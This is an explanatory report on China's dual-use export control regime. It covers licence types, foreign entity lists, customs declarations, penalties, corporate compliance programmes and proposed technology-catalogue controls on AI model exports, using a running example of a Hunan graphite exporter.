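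The Hunan company has applied for a **single-item licence**, which allows one export of a particular item to one end user. A **general licence** allows repeated exports of particular items to one or more end users. An **export certificate** covers routine movements, and the exporter registers each one with MOFCOM instead of going through a full review.

| | Single-item licence | General licence | Export certificate |
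|---|---|---|---|
| Longest validity | One year, but usually six months in practice | Three years | Not fixed; the exporter registers before each export |
| Main conditions | A complete application for the particular sale | A working compliance programme, a record of exporting the items, and fairly stable channels and end users | The export must fit one of the cases in the regulation |
| Typical use | A first sale to a new customer | Regular supplies to known customers | Returning goods after a repair or an exhibition |

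The certificate also covers spare parts for civilian aircraft and aircraft components that go abroad for maintenance. In *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024), the law firm Orrick compares the certificate to a US licence exception.

Companies cannot use either of the easier routes if they have a criminal conviction for dual-use export violations, or a serious administrative penalty within the past five years. Wholly owned Chinese subsidiaries of foreign organisations on the restricted name list are also barred from both.

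The 2024 regulation requires applicants for a general licence to have an export record but does not specify its length or size. MOFCOM's 2009 measures on general licences require at least two years of dual-use exports and offer two classes of licence. Class A covers several countries and requires at least 40 export licences a year for two consecutive years. Class B covers fixed end users in one country and requires 30.

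A Beijing law firm compared the 2009 and 2024 rules for the Japanese trade agency JETRO, which published the result as *両用（デュアル・ユース）品目の輸出包括許可について* (2026). The firm concludes that the 2024 regulation prevails where the two conflict, but that the 2009 thresholds can still define what counts as an export record. If it is right, the Hunan company would have to export on single licences for at least two years before it could qualify, and small exporters might never qualify.

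### Temporary controls on unlisted goods

An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item under **temporary control** and applies in the same way as for a listed one.

Under Article 12 of the 2024 regulation, a temporary control can last up to two years and be extended twice, by up to two years each time, for a maximum of six years. If MOFCOM controlled a new kind of sensor from 1 January 2027, the control could last until the end of 2032, with extensions starting in January 2029 and January 2031. Before each period ends, MOFCOM must review the control and cancel it, extend it or move the item to the permanent list. Article 12 does not address whether MOFCOM could cancel a control after six years and later impose a new one on the same item.

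### When an unlisted item needs a licence

An exporter may need a licence even for goods that are not on a control list or under temporary control. Suppose the Hunan company agrees to sell the cheaper graphite, with a density of 1.70, and then discovers that the Malaysian buyer makes parts for ballistic missiles. The company must apply to MOFCOM for a licence before shipping.

The catch-all provision in Article 12 of the Export Control Law also covers risks that the exporter should have known about, so ignorance is a weak defence for a company that overlooked obvious warnings.

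A danger to "national security and interests" is the hardest to judge of the risks that trigger the duty. In its 2025 guide, MOFCOM tells exporters that gallium nitride phone chargers, optical fibre and some other products containing controlled minerals are currently outside the dual-use controls, except where the risks in Article 12 arise. CISTEC infers that this exception could cover such products when the buyer is on one of China's sanctions lists, because MOFCOM has already declared those buyers a danger to national security. If so, a product sold to a listed buyer could be controlled even if it contains only a small amount of a Chinese mineral. MOFCOM has not announced such a rule.

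MOFCOM has sometimes been more precise about a particular use. Announcement No. 62 of 2025, now suspended, required a licence for uncontrolled goods and services if the exporter clearly knew that they would materially help rare earth mining, refining or magnet-making abroad. That test covers only actual knowledge, while the general duty also covers what an exporter should have known.

### Foreign buyers on the restricted name list and the watch list

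MOFCOM keeps two lists of foreign importers and end users. The **restricted name list** covers those that break their end-use promises, may endanger national security or would use the goods for terrorism. MOFCOM can prohibit or limit their purchases of dual-use items. The **watch list** covers those whose end users or end uses MOFCOM cannot verify because they did not cooperate or did not supply documents in time.

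MOFCOM used both lists against Japanese entities in 2026. On 24 February, MOFCOM (2026) announced that it had put 20 on the restricted name list, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding company, and 20 on the watch list, including the car maker Subaru. On 29 June, MOFCOM (2026) added 20 more to each list, including the engineering company Mitsui E&S on the watch list, for a total of 80. The entities added in June work mainly in defence, aerospace, maritime engineering and related services, according to USITO's *MOFCOM Adds 40 Japanese Entities to Restricted entity list and Watch List* (2026).

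| | Restricted name list | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Exports from China | Prohibited for all dual-use items, unless MOFCOM makes an exception | Possible with a single-item licence |
| Extra documents | A special application to MOFCOM | A risk assessment of the buyer and a written promise that the goods will not add to Japan's military capability |
| Time limit | None stated for the special application | The 45 working days do not apply |
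| Sellers outside China | May not pass on Chinese-made dual-use items | No ban in the announcement |
| Removal | The buyer stops the violations, cooperates and applies | The buyer cooperates with checks and applies |

In the Hunan case, the company would have to abandon the sale if the Malaysian factory were on the restricted name list. If the factory were on the watch list, the company could still apply but could not predict when MOFCOM would reply.

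The February notice on the restricted name list has no removal procedure. Jiang and Xiong (2026) point out in *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* that the 2024 regulation does have one, so a listing need not be permanent. They also warn that MOFCOM can move a company from the watch list to the restricted name list.

MOFCOM said only that it could not verify the end users or end uses of the companies it put on the watch list, and it published no evidence of failed checks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Subaru refused to answer questions, answered them badly or received none. MOFCOM said that Japanese entities acting in good faith had nothing to worry about. But Jiang and Xiong advise exporters to be careful even with Japanese customers that seem to have no connection to defence, because the January 2026 ban on military uses also covers companies on neither list.

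### How the rules work in practice

The best evidence of how long licences take comes from rare earths, because foreign manufacturers have watched the results closely since the controls of April 2025. *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who said that some American companies had waited more than six months for mineral licences by September 2026. Six months is about 125 working days, nearly three times the legal limit.

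That does not prove that MOFCOM broke the rule, because the provincial department may have returned the file, MOFCOM may have been checking the end user, or the case may have gone to the State Council. The foreign buyer has to ask the Chinese exporter which of these happened, because the exporter holds the account in the licensing system. The anonymous sources did not name the companies, so nobody can check the individual cases.

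China's exports of yttrium to the United States rose in 2026 but remained at about half their 2024 level, although China shipped large amounts to other countries. American buyers received none for two months and then 27 tonnes in July. Slow licensing for American buyers would explain this pattern, but the trade figures are only limited evidence.

Reuters also found that several Chinese suppliers were refusing American orders on their own initiative, which caused some of the shortage. Some feared that the goods would be resold to banned users, and others feared that Beijing would punish them for following an American-linked audit programme. China had imposed sanctions in August on the organisation connected with that programme. A sale that a supplier refuses never reaches MOFCOM, so nobody can tell from the trade figures how many applications the ministry rejected or delayed.

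An approval rate would be more useful, but neither MOFCOM nor Reuters gave one. In December 2025 MOFCOM responded to a European business report by saying it had approved all compliant applications for civilian use in good time, according to a Global Times headline. The claim is hard to test because MOFCOM decides which applications are compliant. In 2026 the European Chamber of Commerce in China told Reuters that the procedure had become simpler on paper but that its members still had trouble with it, according to *China Holds Back Key Materials From U.S. Defense Industry* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. The summary also mentions tighter approvals for Indian and Japanese buyers.

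General licences have made some exports easier. On 18 December 2025 MOFCOM confirmed that it had approved the first applications for them from rare earth exporters. The magnet makers JL Mag Rare-Earth, Zhong Ke San Huan and Ningbo Yunsheng obtained general licences that month, according to a Shanghai newspaper cited by JETRO. Reuters reports that exports of many rare earths and magnets have recovered since the controls began, while yttrium, which has aerospace uses, remains scarce. General licences may have contributed to the recovery in magnets, but three known holders are too few to explain much of it.

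Diplomacy also affects the pace. When American officials complained about rare earths, Chinese officials answered that US restrictions on Chinese electronics had violated the Busan truce, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that China had used its rare earth controls very effectively to restrain the US office that runs export controls. She expected Beijing to relax its own controls somewhat around Xi's September visit to Washington.

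MOFCOM made a similar link in public a few weeks later. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that on 15 October MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong offered to keep making rare earth licences easier for Europe and hoped that Europe would in return help to resolve important licensing cases involving Chinese companies. Under the 2024 regulation, the buyer's country is a legitimate factor in assessing risk. However complete its end-user certificate, a European factory cannot control its own government's decisions on Chinese applications.

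## Customs checks and investigations

Customs checks that each shipment has an export licence, and investigators pursue exporters who break the rules. For dual-use items, the State Council's 2024 regulation divides this work between MOFCOM and Customs.

| Job | Who does it | Article of the 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on a licence | MOFCOM, alone or with other departments | 17 |
| Check the licence at the port | Customs | 21 |
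| Question a shipper who has no licence | Customs | 22 |
| Settle a doubtful classification | MOFCOM, at Customs' request or on its own initiative | 22 and 33 |
| Investigate a violation | MOFCOM, alone or with other departments | 31 and 32 |
| Impose an administrative penalty | MOFCOM, or Customs where other laws say so | 45 |

Article 46 leaves crimes to criminal law, which involves the police and prosecutors. SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department enforce the rules on arms exports.

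### When goods arrive without a licence

Under Article 21, the shipper or its customs broker must show Customs the licence for any dual-use item. If they cannot, Customs may not release the goods.

That rule is enough when everyone agrees that the item is controlled. Article 22 covers cases where the shipper presents no licence but Customs has evidence that the goods may need one. Customs must then question the shipper, who must supply documents such as the contract, the performance figures and the main intended use. The goods stay at the port in the meantime.

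Customs set out the steps in Announcement No. 123 of June 2025, which SMM's *Directorate General of Customs and Excise Optimizes Customs Inquiry Work* (2025) gives in English. Suppose the Hunan company from the licensing example ships its cheaper graphite, which is not dense enough to be on the control list, and Customs suspects that it is the controlled grade. Customs sends the company a written notice on Monday 6 July 2026. The company has seven working days, until 15 July, to submit the paper declaration, the contract, test reports and an explanation of why the graphite is not controlled. Three outcomes are possible:

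- Customs accepts that the graphite needs no licence, and the shipment goes ahead.
- Customs finds that it does need one and refuses to release it.
- Customs cannot tell and asks MOFCOM to classify the graphite. Customs then has to follow MOFCOM's conclusion.

Customs and MOFCOM, unlike the company, have no deadline, so a ship may leave without the graphite even if the company turns out to be right.

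CISTEC linked the announcement to the rare earth controls of April 2025. It feared further delays for magnets and noted that checks had already spread to other products. The Han Kun lawyers Jiang, Xiong and Shi think the procedure gives Customs more power to make a first decision on the spot. Article 22 had already allowed Customs to question shippers and hold goods, so the announcement mainly added the seven-day limit and the standard paperwork. Even so, Customs now decides any case it considers clear, and the announcement gives exporters no right to insist that MOFCOM look at the goods.

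Article 22 also requires MOFCOM to notify Customs promptly if it learns that an unlisted item is going to a dangerous user or that an end-user certificate is forged, or if it has had to suspend a licence. Customs must then stop the goods if the exporter has declared them and they are still awaiting release. If the notice arrives after release, MOFCOM has to investigate the export after the fact.

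### New fields on the export declaration

Customs can question a shipper only if something in the shipment raises a suspicion. The tariff code is often little help because one code can cover both controlled and uncontrolled versions of a product. In 2026 Customs began requiring exporters to state on the declaration which version they were shipping.

Customs (2026) started with dredgers in January, when its Announcement No. 9 required exporters to state in the remarks column whether the vessel was a controlled item and, if so, to give its control code. Exporters also had to report technical figures such as digging depth and attach any reply from the export control authorities about the vessel.

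Announcement No. 40, which Customs issued on 15 April 2026, added two fields to the electronic declaration form, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026). The first is an identification code for prohibited, restricted or controlled goods, and the second holds the details that the control rules require. When an exporter enters a tariff code that may cover controlled items, the system prompts them to choose the matching identification code from a menu. Both fields are compulsory only for goods on the relevant lists. The same fields appear on the form for low-value express parcels.

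Two more announcements set detailed rules for particular goods from 30 June. No. 77 covers lathes, milling machines, grinders and similar equipment, and No. 78 covers drones, according to Jp¥online (2026), a news site summarising a JETRO report. The drone rules extend to products with characteristics similar to those of controlled items, as MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026) also reports. An exporter of a drone just below the control threshold must therefore declare that the drone is not a controlled item.

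Yu and Zhang list further requirements in the two announcements. Exporters must give the full legal name of the foreign consignee. Online sellers can no longer use a simplified declaration and must name the actual Chinese manufacturer or seller, not the platform. The lawyers also note that Customs clears goods after a formal review of the exporter's submission. Release is therefore not a ruling that the goods were free of controls, and Customs can revisit a false declaration later.

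In a case that became public in June 2026, a Chinese optics company disclosed that the anti-smuggling bureau of Shanghai Customs had placed its chairman under compulsory measures, which in criminal procedure range from bail to arrest. The company had allegedly declared lenses containing germanium as ordinary optical glass. Customs reportedly reviewed about three years of export records, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026).

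### MOFCOM's enforcement team and its partners

A dedicated MOFCOM enforcement team, set up in 2014, develops the enforcement system and investigates cases. The 2021 white paper, in China Daily's English text, lists the basic methods as site visits, questioning and access to documents. The enforcement authorities can also seal or detain goods, check bank accounts and enter violations in offenders' credit records. Bank records can show who really paid for a shipment, which the export papers may conceal.

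Article 32 of the 2024 regulation requires at least two officers to attend an inspection and to show their credentials and the legal documents. If they do not, the company may refuse to cooperate. For less serious risks, Article 34 lets MOFCOM call a company in for an interview or send it a warning letter before any violation occurs.

MOFCOM's officials could not easily watch exporters across the whole country. The white paper lists the Ministry of Public Security, MIIT, Customs and provincial government departments as its enforcement partners, and cites distance as one of the difficulties this cooperation addresses. It does not set out each partner's tasks, but their other duties suggest what these are. The police investigate crimes, MIIT knows the chemical plants and much of the manufacturing industry, and provincial commerce departments already handle local companies' licence applications.

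The roles of Customs and the police overlap, as the optics case shows, because Customs' anti-smuggling bureaus carry out criminal investigations themselves. In May 2026 the authorities in Dalian detained two Japanese employees of a large Japanese company on suspicion of smuggling restricted goods, reportedly related to rare earths. Morgan Lewis calls it one of the first known detentions of foreigners in such a case. The full facts are not public, so it is unclear whether the two misunderstood the rules or evaded them.

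### Penalties

Fines depend on the kind of violation and usually on the money involved. In the table below, turnover means the value of the illegal business. 500,000 yuan is about 74,000 US dollars.

| Violation | Provision | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting without a licence, outside its terms or despite a ban; splitting an item into parts to avoid a licence | Article 39 of the regulation, which applies Article 34 of the Export Control Law | Confiscation of gains, plus 5 to 10 times turnover of 500,000 yuan or more; otherwise 500,000 to 5 million yuan |
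| Exporter fails to make a required report | Article 40 | Warning; in serious cases confiscation of turnover, plus 5 to 10 times turnover above 500,000 yuan, otherwise 500,000 to 3 million yuan |
| Shipping, customs, e-commerce or finance firm fails to report a suspected violation | Article 40 | Warning and up to 100,000 yuan; 100,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases |
| Inciting or helping others to evade the rules | Article 41 | Confiscation of gains, plus 3 to 5 times gains above 100,000 yuan; otherwise 100,000 to 500,000 yuan |
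| Chinese importer or end user breaks a promise to MOFCOM | Article 42 | Confiscation of gains, plus 3 to 5 times turnover above 500,000 yuan; otherwise 300,000 to 3 million yuan |
| Accepting a foreign government's inspection without MOFCOM's consent | Article 43 | Warning and up to 500,000 yuan; up to 3 million yuan in serious cases, and suspension of business in the worst |

Actual fines can be much lower than the multiples suggest. Jiang, Xiong and Shi describe two Customs decisions from 2025. In Tianjin, a company tried to export 20,440 kilograms of bismuth, worth about 1.6 million yuan, without a licence. It cooperated and withdrew the shipment, and Customs fined it 500,000 yuan. In Shanghai, a trading company declared 6,613 kilograms of magnets, worth about 1.42 million yuan, without the licence required for their samarium content. It later obtained a licence for the same kind of goods,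 but Customs still fined it 425,000 yuan.

Five times the value of the bismuth would have been about 8 million yuan. The Tianjin fine matches the minimum for a case with no illegal turnover, which would make sense if the sale was never completed. The Shanghai fine is below that minimum, so Customs must have reduced the penalty or applied a different rule. Both companies paid roughly 30 per cent of the value of their goods. Two cases are too few to establish a standard rate, but they suggest that a company that cooperates over a single shipment can expect a substantial but not ruinous fine.

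A criminal case is more dangerous because the managers themselves can be prosecuted. The same lawyers warn that once the police treat an export as smuggling, the question changes from whether the company can still produce a licence to whether it meant to evade the controls.

### The campaign against mineral smuggling

In May 2025, the national coordination mechanism's office launched a joint campaign in which these bodies worked on the same cases. The campaign focused on minerals such as rare earths, tungsten, antimony and indium. Investigators looked for false declarations, goods hidden in other cargo and shipments through third countries.

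According to Jiang, Xiong and Shi, MOFCOM, Customs and the police set up channels to share a company's past declarations, shipping data and licence applications. This lets them compare records that don't look suspicious alone. For example, MOFCOM might know that a trader applied for a licence to export two tonnes of antimony, while Customs knows that the trader declared thirty tonnes of "metal products" to the same buyer.

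The lawyers also searched a legal database for penalty decisions mentioning dual-use items and found 99 for 2024 and 238 for 2025, not counting unpublished decisions. The rise probably reflects more enforcement, but China also placed several widely traded minerals under control in 2025, including bismuth and samarium, which created new ways to break the law.

### Reports from the public

MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control also gathers information from the public. Under its Announcement No. 26 of 2026, in force since 1 July, anyone may report a suspected violation involving strategic minerals, online or by telephone. Yu and Zhang count thirteen categories of violation, from exporting without a licence to knowingly shipping goods for an offender. MOFCOM tells people who give their names whether it has accepted the report, and may reward them if the facts prove true. It refuses reports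 that lack usable leads or repeat an old case, and it can have people who file malicious reports punished.

Companies can also report themselves, which MOFCOM will treat as a reason for leniency. A firm that finds an old mistake therefore has an incentive to report it before a dismissed employee or a competitor does.

MOFCOM presented the announcement as a clearer version of an existing system, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre. CISTEC notes that MOFCOM did not define "strategic minerals" and assumes the term includes all the controlled rare earths and metals such as gallium and tungsten. The scheme covers technology as well as goods, which matters because technology can leave the country without passing through a port.

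### A technical file sent over a network

Suppose the Hunan company emails its Malaysian customer controlled instructions for making the dense graphite. It needs a licence to do so, just as it would to ship the graphite, because Article 2 of the 2024 regulation covers technical data as well as goods.

The border checks do not, however, apply to the email. Articles 21 and 22 concern the shipper of export goods, and Customs enforces them by refusing to release the goods. Its declaration rules, Order No. 277 (2025), define a declaration as a report on goods actually imported or exported. The company therefore files no declaration for an email, and Customs has nothing to check or hold. Customs might find the same instructions on a hard drive in a parcel if an officer had reason to open the drive. AI model weights can also leave the country as files, so Customs would have the same difficulty enforcing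 controls on them.

MOFCOM has the best chance of learning about the transfer, but it would usually need help:

- **The company's records.** Inspectors could find the email in the business correspondence that Article 27 obliges the company to keep. They would first need a reason to visit, and an employee's private account might not be among the records.
- **An informant.** Announcement No. 26 covers technology transferred through licensing, joint research, training, employment and consultancy, as CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* explains. A colleague could report the file if graphite counts as a strategic mineral. For other technologies, MOFCOM can still act on a tip under Article 34.
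- **A bank.** Article 36 obliges financial firms to report suspected violations, and a large payment for "technical services" might attract attention. The article also lists freight, delivery, customs and e-commerce firms, but not the email, cloud or telecoms companies that carry files.

Other departments would learn of the transfer only in particular circumstances. Customs might notice a reference to the instructions in a contract submitted for a related graphite shipment. If the file was part of an investment in a Malaysian plant, the authorities that review outbound investment could ask about it under the State Council provisions that took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, assesses some transfers of data abroad, but it relies on companies to apply, and an exporter hiding a transfer from MOFCOM is unlikely to report it to the CAC.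 The police and the Ministry of State Security could find the email in an investigation opened for another reason.

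## Guidance and compliance programmes for companies

Officials would rarely learn that a controlled file had been sent by email unless someone inside the company noticed first. MOFCOM therefore encourages companies to check themselves through an **internal compliance programme**, a system for screening their own exports and customers against the rules. A large manufacturer might have a compliance department with screening software, while a small one might have a trained employee with a checklist.

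### A voluntary programme with practical benefits

Chinese law does not require exporters to have a compliance programme. Article 6 of the State Council's 2024 regulation instructs MOFCOM to publish guidelines and to "encourage and guide" exporters to set up programmes. The same article covers firms that provide exporters with shipping, e-commerce and financial services. MOFCOM's current guidance dates from April 2021, and JETRO describes it as non-binding.

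Every exporter has to follow the rules on licences, records and changes of end use, whether or not it has a compliance programme. Programmes are voluntary, but a company without one is more likely to miss one of these duties.

Compliance programmes are voluntary, but a company needs a working one to get a general licence. This is the main incentive to set one up, and it makes a programme close to a commercial necessity for a company that ships the same controlled item every month.

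MOFCOM's 2021 guidance, which appears in Japanese in CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法第5条に基づく両用品目輸出管理内部コンプライアンスガイドライン及び指導意見の公告について* (2021), offers two other benefits. Companies with good programmes can expect easier licensing, and companies that break the rules can expect lighter penalties if they remove or reduce the harm on their own initiative. The lighter penalties do not depend on having a programme, but a programme can help a company find the violations it needs to repair.

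When the guidance came out, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office suggested that a compliance programme could also help a company persuade prosecutors not to charge it.

### The nine elements

MOFCOM's first guidance on compliance programmes, published in 2007, had six elements, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Releases Guidelines on How to Develop Export Control Compliance Programs* (2021). The 2021 guidance that replaced it has nine. 中国贸易报 (2021), a Chinese trade newspaper, identifies the three additions.

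| Element | What the company does | New in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | The head of the company signs a public promise to obey the export control rules | No |
| Organisational structure | It makes named people responsible and gives them power to stop a sale | No |
| Comprehensive risk assessment | It reviews its products, customers, technology, partners and destinations | Yes |
| Screening procedures | It checks each sale from the first contact to delivery and later servicing | No |
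| Contingency measures | It sets up a way to report suspicions, investigate them and limit the damage | Yes |
| Training | It teaches staff the rules that affect their own jobs | No |
| Compliance audits | It regularly tests whether the procedures work | Yes |
| Record-keeping | It keeps contracts, licences, screening results and correspondence | No |
| Management manual | It puts the rules, procedures and contacts in one document for staff | No |

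The additions require a company to assess its own risks, prepare for a violation and check afterwards whether its procedures worked. MOFCOM also added a longer set of guidelines with sample documents, audit tables and a list of 22 warning signs.

The 2021 guidance covers universities and research institutes as well as exporters, with particular emphasis on technology. MOFCOM's guidelines warn that telephone calls, social media messages and emails can all transfer controlled technology abroad, and that cloud storage also carries a risk. A company must apply for a licence to employ foreign nationals to work on controlled technology or to reveal such technology at a trade fair. CISTEC concluded that the controls probably cover technology shared with foreign employees inside a company, a possibility that had worried Japanese, American and European industry groups.

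### One order in a mid-sized company

Suppose the Hunan graphite company has 200 employees, and a trading company in Turkey asks to buy five tonnes of its dense, controlled grade of graphite. The chairman has already signed a policy statement, and the staff have signed a form confirming they have read it.

The company is too small for the compliance committee that MOFCOM recommends to larger firms, so it has appointed a compliance officer who does not report to the sales manager. MOFCOM advises having a deputy to cover absences and warns against leaving the decision on a complex sale to one person, so even a fairly small exporter needs at least two people who understand the rules.

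MOFCOM's guidelines divide the screening into four stages:

1. **Before signing.** The compliance officer finds the graphite in the company's database of controlled items. She checks the trader against MOFCOM's restricted name list and the UN sanctions lists, then looks for warning signs. The trader will not name the factory that will use the graphite, and it has offered more than the market price. She suspends the order. The sales manager objects, but MOFCOM advises companies to put compliance first in such a conflict. A week later the trader names a foundry whose output fits the order, and she approves the sale.
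2. **Signing the contract.** The company adds a clause that obliges the trader to follow export control rules.
3. **Applying for the licence.** She checks that the foundry's end-user certificate matches the contract and submits the application. The graphite stays in the warehouse until the licence arrives.
4. **Carrying out the contract.** Before shipping, she screens every party again, because the lists may have changed. She also checks the carrier and compares the licence with the shipping documents.

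Two months after the first shipment, a technician visiting the foundry learns that the trader has sent part of the graphite to another company. Under the exporter's contingency measures, the technician reports this to the compliance officer, who stops the remaining shipments, tries to recover any goods still in transit and informs MOFCOM. The exporter's next audit examines why the earlier checks missed the problem, and the case becomes an example in staff training.

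The main weakness of any such programme is that the company that profits from a sale also judges whether the sale is safe. MOFCOM tries to reduce this conflict by recommending that compliance staff be able to block sales and that companies consider compliance when they appraise employees. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager overruled the compliance officer. In 2021 MOFCOM promised to organise evaluations of companies' programmes, and it receives a description of the programme when a company applies for a general licence. 赵 and 金 (2024), in *《两用物项出口管制条例》于2024年12月1日施行*, expected the ministry to assess programmes more closely under the new regulation.

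### Who advises companies

MOFCOM writes the general guidance. It opened an online information service for exporters in 2021, and its Bureau of Security and Control collects companies' comments on the compliance guidelines. The ministry's March 2025 guide for applicants answers 66 common questions, including some about compliance programmes.

Provincial commerce departments are closer to most exporters than MOFCOM is. In its 2021 guidance, MOFCOM promised to organise or support training by these departments and by industry bodies. The departments already receive licence applications, so they can see which local companies keep making the same mistakes.

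Nuclear exporters have their own compliance guidelines, according to the 2021 white paper, which does not name the body that issued them. CAEA probably advises these companies, since it reviews their exports. A nuclear company that also sells dual-use equipment would need MOFCOM's guidance as well.

Article 8 of the 2024 regulation directs chambers of commerce and associations to offer their members information, advice and training on dual-use controls. Article 11 allows MOFCOM to consult them when it revises the control list, so they can also pass companies' views to the government. A semiconductor association, for example, could explain a new technical threshold to its members and warn MOFCOM if the threshold covers ordinary consumer chips.

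MOFCOM consults outside experts on licence applications, and in the 2021 guidance it planned to use experts to advise companies on their compliance programmes. The same specialist could therefore help a company design its checks and later advise MOFCOM on that company's licence application. Article 5 of the regulation requires experts to be impartial, but the regulation has no specific rule for this situation.

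MOFCOM encourages compliance staff to attend government training and courses run by law firms and consultancies. Companies can also hire outside auditors.

### Asking MOFCOM whether a product is controlled

A company that cannot classify its product can send MOFCOM an online inquiry. It should first check the control list and the published answers, because the ministry may already have dealt with that product. For example, CISTEC's translation of the 2025 answers shows that graphite gaskets reinforced with metal or glass fibre are currently outside the controls, unless the catch-all provision applies.

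If the Hunan company develops a new graphite plate that the answers do not cover, it takes these steps:

1. It measures the plate's purity, strength and density, the properties that the control list uses. A brochure that describes the plate as "high quality" would not help MOFCOM.
2. It sends MOFCOM the figures, with the plate's main uses and the reason for its doubt. Unlike a licence application, an inquiry does not require the electronic key that identifies a company on MOFCOM's system.
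3. It can include several models in one inquiry if their main technical figures are the same.
4. When MOFCOM has finished its review, the company downloads the reply as a letter.

Article 14 of the regulation requires MOFCOM to answer "in a timely fashion" but sets no number of days, so a company should ask before it promises a delivery date. MOFCOM's reply letter is valid for six months, so a company that wants a current answer for a regular product has to ask twice a year.

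MOFCOM's reply covers the product but not the buyer, so the catch-all provision still applies. A compliance programme therefore has to screen customers even for products that MOFCOM has cleared.

### Evidence that the guidance works

Early outreach included seminars with the United States. At one in Shanghai on 17 and 18 September 2003, officials from MOFCOM, CAEA, Customs and the Foreign Ministry's arms control department gave presentations on China's export controls. One presentation covered the procedure for registering exporters and approving sales.

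The 2021 white paper also mentions several seminars with the United States on identifying controlled goods, intended to improve enforcement skills. Better-trained officials may catch more violations and advise companies better, but the white paper does not report whether either happened.

The University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security assessed countries' export control systems in *Nonproliferation Export Controls: A Global Evaluation*. Such assessments can show whether a country has the necessary laws and institutions, but many companies in a country that does well may still not know the rules.

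Huang's 2012 study compared China's rules with those of three international export control groups: one for missiles, one for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and one for chemical and biological items. He found the rules largely in line with theirs but considered enforcement a lasting weakness. The government had publicized only four or five penalty cases, which suggested continuing problems with small and medium-sized companies.

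Huang recommended more training for officials and for managers at Chinese defence companies. He did not test whether earlier training had changed their behaviour, so the study shows a need for outreach but not whether it works. The low number of cases could mean few violations or few investigations. Huang favoured the second explanation because officials seemed unwilling to pursue large state-owned companies.

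The 2021 white paper gives the most specific later figure, reporting that more than 20 training sessions and seminars had recently drawn around 30,000 people a year. That is an average of up to 1,500 people per session, which suggests large lectures rather than detailed help with a company's own procedures. The white paper does not report how many companies these people came from, whether some attended more than once, or what they did differently afterwards, so the figure does not show whether their companies check customers before shipping.

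A better test would compare violations at similar companies with and without training, or have independent auditors examine a sample of programmes. China does not appear to have published a study of either kind, or a count of companies with working programmes. The three magnet makers known to hold general licences provide a little evidence, because MOFCOM must have accepted that their programmes worked. But they had a strong commercial reason to meet the ministry's conditions, so their success is weak evidence about smaller companies that export controlled goods only occasionally.

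## Exports of technology and AI models

Technology that is not on the dual-use list may still be controlled under the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which covers know-how that the government wants to keep in China or keep track of, whether or not it has a military use. Until July 2025 the catalogue included traditional Chinese building techniques. In October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry, MOST, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including the weights of the largest models.

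### How the technology catalogue works

JETRO explains that China sorts technology into three classes:

- **Prohibited** technology may not leave the country.
- **Restricted** technology needs an export licence.
- **Free** technology is everything that the catalogue leaves out. The exporter needs no licence but must register the contract.

The catalogue is based on a State Council regulation on technology trade and on the Foreign Trade Law, which the legislature revised in December 2025, effective March 2026. Under Article 20 of the law, MOFCOM draws up and adjusts the catalogue with other State Council departments. With the State Council's approval, Article 20 also lets MOFCOM temporarily restrict a technology that is not in the catalogue, according to *AI出海与出口管制*, a Mondaq article on Chinese manufacturers that sell AI-equipped products in Europe.

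The government can list a technology on broader grounds than it can list an item in the dual-use system. Under the 2023 edition of the catalogue, it may ban an export to protect national security, the public interest, public morals, the environment, or human, animal or plant life; to keep a treaty commitment; or because another law requires the ban.

Some technologies could fall under both the technology catalogue and the dual-use export control regime. When MOFCOM and MOST issued the catalogue's 2023 edition and adjusted it in July 2025, they said both times that technology with both civilian and military uses comes under export control. An AI system that finds flaws in software could fit that description, but in 2026 the ministries proposed adding such systems to the catalogue. The dual-use regime's catch-all provision and restricted name list would therefore not automatically apply to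 them.

The two systems also define an export differently. The Export Control Law covers some transfers that take place inside China. For the catalogue, the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China, according to MOFCOM's published answers on the 2026 draft.

### What the provinces decide

In dual-use licensing, provincial commerce departments check files and forward them to MOFCOM, but they have more power over restricted technologies. Under measures that MOFCOM and MOST issued in 2009, a provincial commerce department decides applications to export these technologies together with the province's science department. The commerce department reviews the trade aspects and the science department reviews the technology.

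A battery company in Hunan that wants to license a restricted process to a factory in Hungary must apply to Hunan's commerce department before it starts serious negotiations. The two departments have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the company receives a letter of intent, which allows it to negotiate and sign a contract. It then submits the contract, and the commerce department has another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract has no effect until the company receives the licence. National Law Review (2026) describes the same two stages in its guide to the new proposals.

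If the AI entries followed this procedure, officials in Zhejiang province would decide applications from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both based in Hangzhou. MOFCOM may prefer to decide such cases itself, but it does not mention the provinces in its published answers.

MOST has signed every version of the catalogue, but MOFCOM seems to do most of the national administration. The public had to send comments on the 2026 draft to MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The bureau also handles dual-use licences. Companies may take questions to either ministry. MOFCOM says the two ministries prepared the draft with the departments responsible for each industry, commissioned assessments from research institutes and industry bodies, and listened to the main companies. The Mondaq article mentions reports from July 2026 that regulators were already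 discussing graded controls on frontier models with leading AI firms.

### Algorithms in 2020, batteries in 2025

MOFCOM and MOST have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In August 2020 they restricted exports of two AI technologies, personalised recommendations based on data analysis and interactive AI interfaces. The first Trump administration had just threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Recommendations are central to TikTok, so a buyer that wanted the algorithm would have needed Chinese permission. Both entries are still in the catalogue.

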